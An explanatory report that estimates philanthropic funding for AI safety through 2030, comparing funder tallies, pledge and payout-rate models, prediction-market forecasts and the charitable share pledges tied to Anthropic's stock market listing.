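# Projections of AI safety funding growth through 2030

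## What counts as AI safety money, and how much there is now

AI safety funding is money for work that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It pays for research into whether AI models do what their makers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, analysis of how governments might regulate AI, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Most counts leave out what AI companies spend on safety in-house, since the companies seldom publish the figure.

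AI safety funding was tiny until recently. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese cites an early estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. McAleese's own count for 2024 was $111 million. For 2026, the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of donors that the online grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, total about $1.85 billion. Funding has clearly grown, but the three counts cover different things, so a growth rate calculated from them would mean little.

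AI safety funding could grow far beyond its current level in the next few years. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and some of its shareholders have promised to give away much of their wealth. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also plans a listing, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in it. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. How much of that wealth reaches AI safety by 2030 depends on how shares are turned into grants and on the field's current size.

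### Who pays

Foundations and philanthropic advisers supply most of the traceable money. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it reported giving more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

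Some individuals give large sums through their own organizations. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, has for years funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks panels of outside evaluators where his money should go. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI, in which case a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt established donors as well as new ones.

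Governments fund safety work through national AI safety institutes and research agencies. Companies pay for their own safety teams and sometimes support outside researchers. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Some funds combine money from several kinds of source. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several of the private funders in Manifund's list. Adding up separate government, company and foundation announcements therefore risks counting that fund several times.

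### From a share to a grant

An equity pledge is a promise to donate company shares or the money from selling them. For example, an engineer at an AI company who owns shares worth $10 million on paper might promise to give half of them away. Some pledges are legally binding, while others rely only on the donor's word.

While the company is private, the engineer has few ways to turn shares into cash. A stock market listing, or initial public offering, changes that by letting anyone buy the shares at a public price. But a lock-up normally bars insiders from selling or transferring most of their shares for a period after the listing, commonly about six months. When Anthropic published its listing documents in October 2026, the tracker in *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026) treated them only as a signal about timing, because they set neither an offer price nor lock-up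 terms.

Once free to give, the engineer can put the money in a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account that lets the donor take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later, or set up a private foundation, which is typically funded by one person, family or company. Tax rules favour DAFs for people who own unlisted shares, such as startup staff. A DAF's sponsor is a public charity, a type of organisation that draws its support from many donors, and someone who gives unlisted shares to a public charity can generally deduct their market value. Someone who gives them to a private foundation can generally deduct only what they cost, which may be almost nothing for an early employee. American law also requires a private foundation to distribute roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year, but sets no such minimum for public charities or for individual DAF accounts.

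The payout rate is the share of a charitable pool that its owner grants out in a year, and the safety share is the fraction of those grants that goes to AI safety. If the engineer puts the promised $5 million into a DAF, grants out 10 percent a year and gives 30 percent of that to AI safety, the field receives $150,000 in the first year. Forecasts in the billions are calculated the same way. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, whose founders have cared about AI risk for a decade, put about a third of its 2025 giving into AI safety.

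A funding figure may refer to commitments, which are money a funder has promised, grants, which are money awarded to a named recipient, or disbursements, which are money paid out. Manifund relays figures that the trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, so its commitments were about four times its disbursements. Commitments can also include non-cash support, such as technical help or credits for a company's products.

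Multi-year grants also make it harder to measure how much is spent each year. In 2025, Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. A database records the whole sum in the year of the award, and as McAleese points out, this makes yearly totals fluctuate even when the underlying work has changed little.

### The count for 2025 and 2026

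The table gives Manifund's entries as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last row is a simple sum of each column.

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
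| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
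| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 | Yearly slice of a multi-year promise |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, scaled to a year |
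| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Manifund's estimate |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | |

On these figures, giving more than triples in a year, and Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half of the rise. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the organisation reported $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

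Outsiders can confirm about half of the $1 billion entry. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds that Manifund counts. At least $240 million more had been announced but was not in the database, most of it a single $160 million grant to an organisation named Resolution. Together, these grants give named recipients roughly $527 million, though some of it covers more than one year. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient was heading for about $2 billion across all causes in 2026, with around half going to global health. That leaves about $1 billion for AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and all other causes. The $1 billion entry is therefore plausible, but if it is wrong, it is more likely to be somewhat high than far too low.

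The donors are also mostly long-standing ones. The first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published in summer 2026, noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Astralis and the GTR fund, both added to the list later, weaken that observation slightly. But the tripling in 2026 comes mainly from established donors giving more, and little of it so far comes from the wealth that stock market listings of AI companies may release.

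### How firm the totals are

The summer version of the Bulletin added up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, almost the same as the November totals. The totals are close partly by luck, since between the two versions Manifund cut Longview's entry by $150 million, doubled the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, and added $100 million for Astralis.

Longview's entry shows how such estimates are made. Longview is an advisory organisation that designs giving plans for rich clients and recommends grants to them, so most of the money never passes through accounts that it has to publish. Its website gave a running total of the money it had directed to AI risk since 2018, which was $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The compiler treated the difference, $177 million, as half a year's giving and doubled it to get $354 million, rounded to $350 million.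 This assumes that the second half of the year would match the first, and that all the new money on the website had moved since January, though part of the increase might have been an overdue update. In November Manifund replaced the estimate with $200 million, a goal from an old Longview hiring page. If the website was right, Longview had already reached nearly nine-tenths of that goal by June, and the new entry is too low.

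Double counting has little effect on the table's total. Some funders in the table pass money to others. Coefficient supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining cash into Lightcone Commons. But BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund together account for only $68 million of the 2026 column, so removing all four would lower the total by less than 4 percent. Combining funders' lists with recipients' announcements carries a greater risk of double counting. For instance, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to a research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and most of that money should already be in those funders' own figures.

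Omissions, on the other hand, make the table's totals too low. It has no line for governments or for research inside companies. Manifund also leaves out some private donors, including the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that made $7 million of grants in 2025. The table gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, which paid out over $30 million in its first 18 months, so the 2025 total is probably a little too low and the growth into 2026 a little too high.

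Funding figures can change even after the year has ended. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 figure for one of Coefficient's two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because the organisation had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Manifund keeps a second count in a grant database called Trace. *Announcing Trace*, published in August 2026, reported $2.8 billion of recorded funding since 2003, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. This running total rises when Manifund finds old grants as well as when donors make new ones. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong. Trace is useful for looking up who funded whom, but it doesn't provide a yearly baseline.

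### Strict and broad counts

A strict count includes only work on the behaviour, oversight and governance of advanced AI. A broad count adds neighbouring causes such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, jobs or child safety. There are decent arguments for either. AI could help someone build a biological weapon, so paying for better detection of new pathogens reduces a risk that AI makes worse. But that money pays for biologists and laboratory equipment, not for research into whether an AI model is deceiving its users.

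Manifund aims for a strict count of AI safety money, but its total falls between a strict count and a broad one. It includes all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 giving, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86 percent of that to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The $100 million for Macroscopic is an upper limit on all its giving, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million would shrink most under a strict definition, because its "AI resilience" programme covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. The Foundation had published no list of those grants by 1 November, so nobody outside it can say how much the figure would shrink.

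There are three defensible figures for Coefficient's 2025 funding. Its main AI fund lists $324 million in grants, its September statement gives $351 million, and Manifund's table shows $409 million because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks in general.

Differences in scope also seem to explain why Manifund's table gives $0.57 billion for 2025, while *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville 2026) starts its model from $0.22 billion, described as "strict" AI safety. The lower figure is less than the $351 million that Coefficient alone reports for that year, but a strict count for 2024 was also far below Coefficient's own figure. In that count, McAleese credited Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) with $63.6 million, while Coefficient reports $168 million. Coefficient's figure is 2.6 times McAleese's, the same ratio as between Manifund's and Chuzeville's totals for 2025.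 Doubling McAleese's 2024 total of $111 million for the whole field, in line with the growth Coefficient reported from 2024 to 2025, also gives $0.22 billion. Chuzeville does not show how the baseline was calculated, so this is only a reconstruction, and grants that Coefficient published late or not at all may explain part of the difference in 2024. Still, funding in 2025 could be around $0.2 billion on a strict count and nearly $0.6 billion on a looser one.

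Manifund's $0.57 billion for 2025 is the better base for forecasting because readers can check it line by line and see which entries are guesses. The $1.85 billion for 2026 is mostly plans and targets, and will remain so until funders publish what they gave. A forecaster who prefers the strict baseline has to apply the same strict definition through 2030, because the choice of baseline changes how large the projected growth looks. Chuzeville's central case, for example, has $6.84 billion a year available to the field in 2028, which is 31 times the strict baseline but 12 times Manifund's 2025 total.

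## How forecasters turn shareholdings into yearly grants

The simplest way to forecast AI safety funding is to assume a constant growth rate. Starting from Manifund's figure of $1.85 billion for 2026, funding would have to grow about 28 percent a year to reach $5 billion in 2030, or about 52 percent a year to reach $10 billion. Both rates are below recent growth. Coefficient's own figure for AI safety roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and Manifund's total for the field more than tripled from 2025 to 2026.

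Forecasters who extend past growth must choose among those rates, and the results differ widely. Funding would reach about $30 billion in 2030 if it doubled every year, and about $212 billion if it grew at its 2025–26 rate for four more years. The larger figure is more than a third of the $617 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2025. Past growth is also a poor guide because it came mainly from established donors, and no earlier year in the record includes anything like the AI companies' stock market listings.

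Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the platform's head, ties safety funding to the size of the AI industry instead. It put AI spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and safety spending at hundreds of millions, a ratio between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. If the ratio holds, safety funding grows as fast as the industry, and it grows faster if people become more worried. The talk also compared AI safety with climate change, on which nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year. The ratio is too imprecise for forecasting, since $500 billion of AI spending would imply anywhere from $0.5 billion to $5 billion for safety. The climate comparison gives no date by which AI safety spending might catch up.

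### The chain from shares to grants

Most forecasts of the new AI money start from who owns what. For each source, they multiply a chain of factors:

yearly safety money = company value × stake × part pledged × part honoured × part available by that year × payout rate × safety share

Company value is the total price of all the company's shares. The stake is the percentage that one owner or group holds, and it falls when the company issues new shares to others. The part pledged is the fraction of their wealth that donors have promised to give, such as the 80 percent that Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away. The part honoured is how much of that promise they keep.

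Timing is a separate factor because a donor who intends to keep a promise may still hold shares under a lock-up, or may choose to wait. This factor is the fraction that the donor has been able to sell or give away by a given year. Multiplying the first five factors gives the charitable pool, and multiplying that pool by the payout rate and safety share gives one year's grants for AI safety.

The forecaster then adds up the sources and caps the sum at the field's absorptive capacity, which is the additional amount organisations can spend in a year without the quality of their work falling sharply. Funders have to hold any money above the cap for a later year or give it to another cause.

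Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them changes that source's result in the same proportion. A payout rate of 5 percent instead of 10 halves the yearly grants, and so does a donor who gives only half of what they pledged. Small errors in the same direction compound. If all seven factors are 20 percent too high, the result is about 3.6 times the true figure, and if all are 20 percent too low, it is about a fifth of the true figure.

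Errors in the same direction are quite likely because several of the factors depend on the same events. A crash in AI share prices would shrink the pools, and might also make donors slower to sell and more willing to delay their pledges. Forecasters can determine the first two factors from market prices and company filings, at least for a listed company, but the last few depend on decisions that most of the new donors have yet to make.

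### Ransohoff's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), an essay from May 2026 that started a long debate among professional grantmakers. It adds up three pools using valuations from that month, when both companies were still private.

The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the company's $850 billion valuation. Anthropic's cofounders together owned between 12 and 18 percent of Anthropic, which was worth $900 billion. Ransohoff used 13 percent and multiplied by the 80 percent they had pledged, which gives about $90 billion. For Anthropic's employees, she started from an outside estimate, made when the company was worth $350 billion, that their DAFs would hold $20–40 billion. She raised it to $60 billion.

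The three pools total about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that their owners would want to spend 10 percent a year, which gives $37 billion a year.

Her inputs for Anthropic are fairly cautious. A founders' stake of 18 percent would make their pool $130 billion instead of her $90 billion. Scaling the estimate for employees in proportion to the company's value would give $51–103 billion, and her $60 billion is near the bottom of that range.

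Ransohoff reached the upper figure of $100 billion a year by changing only two factors. She supposed that both companies double in value and that donors, worried about the arrival of powerful AI, spend 15 percent a year instead of 10. Together, these changes triple the result to $111 billion, which she rounded down. Her only evidence for them was the companies' growth so far and the donors' likely sense of urgency.

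Ransohoff called both figures target annual spending, meaning what donors would like to give if they could find enough good things to fund. Neither is a forecast of AI safety funding. She assumed that donors honour every pledge and that all the money is available at once, and she left out the share that would go to AI safety because she was interested in philanthropy as a whole.

Readers who want a figure for one cause have to estimate its share of the total themselves. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* does this for sub-Saharan Africa, starting from $50 billion a year. It assumes that half of the new donors care about global development and give 30 percent of their money to it, which makes $7.5 billion. It then assumes that two-thirds of that goes to sub-Saharan Africa, which makes $5 billion. The result depends almost entirely on these three fractions,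 which are guesses.

AI safety forecasts have the same weakness. If AI safety received 10 percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion, it would get $3.7 billion, but if it received one-third, the share Coefficient gives it, it would get about $12 billion.

Her total also omits some donors. Africa Jobs Fund lists OpenAI's employees, early investors in Anthropic, and staff at trading firms who have had several very good years. These donors would add to the pools, though nobody has shown how much of their wealth they intend to give away.

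### Chuzeville's model

Chuzeville's July 2026 model adds the steps that Ransohoff skipped. It starts with nearly the same wealth, then accounts for when the shares become available, how much donors pay out each year, and how much of that goes to AI safety, strictly defined. The table compares the two calculations in billions of dollars. Its third column applies Ransohoff's 10 percent to each of her pools.

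| Source | Ransohoff: pool | Ransohoff: yearly, all causes | Chuzeville: pool | Chuzeville: yearly, strict AI safety, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 22 | 221.5 | 3.17 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 9 | 78.3 | 3.68 |
| Anthropic's employees | 60 | 6 | 10.9 | not included |
| **Total** | **370** | **37** | **310.7** | **6.84** |

Most of the gap between the two wealth totals comes from the estimates for Anthropic's employees. Replacing Chuzeville's $10.9 billion for this group with Ransohoff's $60 billion would bring Chuzeville's pools to $359.8 billion. As Chuzeville points out, agreement on total wealth doesn't show whether $6.84 billion a year is right, since that figure depends mostly on the factors applied later.

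In the base case, yearly funding is $0.41 billion in 2027, jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat until 2035. The jump comes from a single assumption, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders both gain access to much of their wealth in 2028. The model predates Anthropic's listing. If Anthropic's lock-up lasts the usual six months or so, its founders could start selling or giving away shares in spring 2027, and part of the jump could come sooner. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its part could come later.

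The model's 17-fold leap from 2027 to 2028 also looks bigger than it would be in practice, because the yearly figures cover only the Foundation and the founders. The 2027 figure is $0.41 billion, although Coefficient alone plans to give $1 billion in 2026. As a rough correction, we can add $1.6 billion to each year, which is Manifund's 2026 total without the OpenAI Foundation. Funding then rises from about $2 billion in 2027 to $8.4 billion in 2028. This mixes a strict count with a looser one, but the fourfold rise probably describes the base case better. Both totals are for money available to the field, and in the model the field can use only a small part of it at first.

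The OpenAI Foundation's pool is 2.8 times as large as the founders', but the founders supply more of the safety money. In the model, the founders' yearly AI safety grants equal about 4.7 percent of their pool, while the Foundation's equal about 1.4 percent of its own. If both could use their whole pool and paid out a tenth of it each year, 47 percent of the founders' giving and 14 percent of the Foundation's would go to AI safety. This difference is plausible because the founders started a company out of worry about the risks of AI, while the Foundation also has large programmes in health and other fields.

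But the ranking could easily change. If the Foundation gave 1.7 percent of its pool to AI safety instead of 1.4 percent, it would match the founders. The largest funder also changes across Chuzeville's other cases. The founders supply about 61 percent of the money in the bear case, where events go badly for funding, and 54 percent in the base case. The OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57 percent in the bull case, where events go well. A forecast of total funding is therefore also a forecast of who will decide what gets funded, which is at least as uncertain as the total.

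The size of the founders' stake in Anthropic affects the result a lot, even though it sounds easy to measure. According to Chuzeville, each percentage point they own adds about $326 million a year to strict AI safety funding. That is about one and a half times the model's strict figure for the whole field in 2025, though only a little over half of Manifund's. Ransohoff's range for the stake is six points wide, which alone would shift the model's yearly result by almost $2 billion.

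Leaving out employees also matters. If they gave 4.7 percent of their pool to AI safety each year, as the founders do in the model, they would add $0.5 billion a year from a pool of $10.9 billion, or $2.8 billion from a pool of $60 billion. Chuzeville describes the model as a scenario and invites people to challenge its inputs, and the employees' pool would be a good place to begin.

### How fast donors pay out

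Critics have attacked Ransohoff's 10 percent payout rate more than any other input. She thought it was fairly conservative, because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds (DAFs) pay out 20 to 25 percent.

Other estimates agree with both ranges. *Slow Philanthropy* (Bradach, 2026) gives payout rates of about 7 percent for private foundations and about 25 percent for DAFs. Bradach cofounded Bridgespan, a nonprofit that advises charities and wealthy donors. An industry report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* gives the numbers behind the DAF rate. American DAFs held $326 billion in fiscal 2024 and granted $64.9 billion, and their reported payout rate was 25.3 percent.

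This rate divides a year's grants by the assets at the end of the previous year. Using the assets at the end of the same year, which were more than a quarter higher, gives 20 percent. That probably explains why some people say DAFs pay out a fifth of their money and others say a quarter.

There are good reasons to expect less from the donor-advised funds (DAFs) of AI company staff. Part of what DAFs pay out goes to other DAFs and hasn't yet reached a working charity. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), who run the charity GiveDirectly and the donor network Founders Pledge, call that part substantial in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*. They add that DAF sponsors usually earn fees on the money they hold, so the sponsors have no financial reason to hurry donors.

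The average payout rate for donor-advised funds (DAFs) also reflects a very different kind of donor. The average account holds about $92,000, while an early Anthropic employee might put in many millions at once. Bradach notes that some accounts sit inactive for years, and that some observers think the largest ones pay out most slowly. DAFs also took in $89.6 billion in 2024, more than they granted. Some of those grants may have come from people who fill and empty their accounts every year, which would raise the average without helping much to predict how someone with a sudden fortune would give.

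Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, raised a more basic objection in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 Asterisk debate with Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year.

The research behind such figures is reasonably solid. In *Four Pathways to Greater Giving* (2018), Ditkoff, Powell and colleagues estimated that nearly 2,000 American households with over $500 million gave a total of about $45 billion in 2017, or 1.2 percent of their $3.7 trillion in assets. They thought the $45 billion might be off by 10 to 15 percent. Bradach found about the same rate in 2023, after these households had become much richer.

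Public promises to give have made little difference. Since 2010, about 200 of the richest Americans have signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. Bradach cites research by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, which found that fewer than half of the signers who have died met that threshold. Among living signers, only one family, Laura and John Arnold, had done so. These findings are incomplete because wills and estates are often private, and most signers still have time to give. But a forecast that ends in 2030 can't count money given after that year, even if the donor eventually keeps the promise.

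The 1.2 percent rate still should not replace Ransohoff's 10 percent, because it is a share of everything a household owns, including wealth the household never meant to give away. Ransohoff's rate applies to money already promised to charity or held by a charitable organisation. More than half of Ransohoff's $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no family fortune to protect. Reich's objection applies mainly to Anthropic's founders, who still own their shares personally.

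On Ransohoff's figures, the founders' whole stake is worth $117 billion. If they gave away 1.2 percent of that a year, as very rich Americans usually do, they would give $1.4 billion a year to all causes, compared with $9 billion under her method. Chuzeville's base case has them giving $3.68 billion a year to AI safety alone. If the model starts from the same 80 percent pledge, that is nearly 4 percent of their total wealth, or about three times the usual rate for all causes.

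Giving each of Ransohoff's pools its own rate produces a more realistic total. If the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5 percent, the legal minimum for private foundations, the employees' DAFs pay out 20 percent, and the founders give 1.2 percent of their wealth, the total for all causes is about $24 billion a year, two-thirds of Ransohoff's figure. If the employees' DAFs behave more like foundations and pay out 7 percent, the total falls to about $17 billion. The objection is serious, but it lowers the estimate by a third to a half, less than the nine-tenths suggested by simply replacing 10 percent with 1.2 percent.

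Donors from AI companies may also give away their money faster than other rich people. Berger thought they might, and called a rate of around 10 percent "not a crazy assumption", though he stressed that the early years are especially hard to predict. Reich himself gave the best reason to expect faster giving, which is that someone who believes AI will transform the world within 10 or 20 years has little reason to save money for later, both because the dangers come first and because a richer world might need less charity.

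A rate of 10 percent is also less extreme than it sounds. Ditkoff and colleagues calculated that a family whose investments earn 9 percent a year would have to give away more than 11 percent a year to halve its fortune in two decades. Anthropic's founders could not give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes at a rate near 1.2 percent, but they could leave most of the giving until after 2030.

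Few major billionaires have consistently given away a tenth of their fortunes each year. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the donor advisory firm Geneva Global, quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of almost none besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney. Even Moskovitz and Tuna, who have long intended to give away their fortune while alive, took time to increase their giving. *Predicting Open Phil Grants*, a post proposing questions for forecasters, asked when their foundation would first give away 5 percent of Moskovitz's wealth in a year.

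For money already in a foundation or a DAF, 10 percent is a fair guess, and perhaps 5 percent a cautious one. For shares that founders still hold personally, a forecaster should treat 10 percent as optimistic until the first full year of giving after the lock-up shows otherwise.

### What prediction markets add

A few public forecasting questions cover AI safety funding, but none of them is much use for predicting the total in 2030.

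The most ambitious forecast is on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. *Will non-profit funding for AI safety reach 100 billion US dollars* asks whether this will happen in any year before 2030, and in September 2025 its price implied a 38 percent chance. That is hard to take seriously, because funding would have to nearly quadruple every year from 2027 to 2029, and $100 billion is the total for all causes in Ransohoff's upper scenario. The person who wrote the question also decides the answer, using whichever estimates seem most credible, so some traders may have been betting on a generous definition of AI safety. On a related question with a far lower threshold, traders gave an 81 percent chance that national governments will together spend more than $100 million a year on AI alignment by 2030.

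Metaculus, a site where users submit forecasts without betting, has questions about one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). In an early question, *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area*, tetraspace (2021) asked about AI risk grants in 2021. The 27 forecasters came reasonably close, expecting $50.3 million when the actual total was $64.1 million.

Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. Charles (2021) asked the same question about 2025 in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*. When the question closed in May of that year, the 23 forecasters' estimate was $75.5 million. Coefficient's main AI fund lists $324 million of grants for 2025, more than four times as much.

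The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is already out of date. In November 2025 it was $157 million, with a range from $66.5 million to $473 million. Coefficient plans to give about $1 billion in 2026 across AI and other catastrophic risks, so its AI grants may well pass the top of that range four years early. *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources*, a post about the whole series, had warned that an internal projection from Open Philanthropy would deserve far more weight than these forecasts. Only about 20 people answered the 2030 question, and none had special insight into what the funder's main donors would decide.

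## Anthropic's founders, staff and Public Benefit Fund

Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, forecasters of charitable money from the company had to guess its value and how much of it each group owned. The listing removed much of that guesswork. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that staff and others are due to receive as well as those they already hold.

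The share price has swung widely since trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November. It closed at $87.64 on 23 November. That week it fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December the shares reached $123.18 and closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that closing price, Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion.

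Anthropic's share price is likely to swing more before donors can sell much. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) says that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, which could lift the price further. But Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thinks insider sales after lock-ups expire could decide whether the price holds.

The listing itself gave future donors little cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised from the listing and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies at nearly $120 billion, including extra shares for the banks that ran the listing. Only about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders. The rest went to Anthropic, which plans to spend it on computing power and other business needs.

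### What the pledges are worth

On Anthropic's first day of trading, the technology news site TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, divides the estimate into three parts: $80 billion of shares held by the company's new Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion pledged by staff, and $53 billion that the company would add to match the staff pledges. The estimate leaves out the founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares.

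All of these promises are in shares, so their dollar value changes daily. TechCrunch used a price of about $95 per share, and dividing its figures by that price gives the number of shares behind each one. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the founders' holdings at roughly 1.69 billion shares, so their pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The table shows the value of each part at four share prices, in billions of dollars. The totals are sums of the rounded entries.

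| | Shares (millions) | $73.85 (late-November low) | $83 (offer price) | $95 (TechCrunch) | $119.68 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 63 | 70 | 80 | 101 |
| Staff pledges | 242 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 29 |
| Company matches | 558 | 41 | 46 | 53 | 67 |
| **TechCrunch's total** | **1,647** | **122** | **136** | **156** | **197** |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 | 100 | 112 | 128 | 162 |
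| **Total with founders** | **2,999** | **222** | **248** | **284** | **359** |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $3 billion to the total. Between the late-November low and 3 December, the promised shares gained $137 billion in value without anyone giving more. That gain is about 74 times what Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026. A forecast based on the value of these shares therefore needs to include the share price used and its date.

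The staff figures are the least certain in the table because they rest on TechCrunch's estimate. One check on them is Anthropic's expectation that the Fund and all earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The 3 billion shares in the table are just under 18 percent of the fully diluted total in June 2026. If Anthropic was rounding up from 18 percent, the two figures agree. If it meant exactly 20 percent, staff pledges and matches together come to about 1.2 billion shares, 50 percent more than TechCrunch's estimate.

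Donors could not sell all these shares quickly at today's price. They have pledged three times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering. Selling a tenth of them each year would put about 300 million shares on the market annually, a little under a third of the number sold in the offering, and investors could probably absorb that easily. A rush to sell as soon as the lock-ups end would probably lower the value of every donor's remaining pledge.

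### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a month before the listing. The company has since contributed 846.8 million shares to it, equal to 5 percent of Anthropic's fully diluted total at the end of June. The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. This flexible legal form lets it make donations, investments or direct payments to people.

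This commitment is firmer than a pledge in one respect, because Anthropic has already moved the shares. But Anthropic owns the LLC, so it still controls the shares, and no charity has a published claim to them. Anthropic chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. That choice also frees the Fund from the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations, which would require about $5 billion a year at the 3 December price.

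The Fund could grow soon. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to it for every 50 percent rise in value above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold near $124.50. The shares came within $1.32 of that threshold on 3 December. Another 2 percent would be worth about $45 billion at that point and would increase the Fund by more than two-fifths.

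Even at $124.50, the extra shares are at the board's discretion. The announcement is unclear about later steps. The next would come at $166 if each step adds half of the original $83, or at about $187 if each is 50 percent above the one before. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the valuation milestones and the Fund's governance in the coming months.

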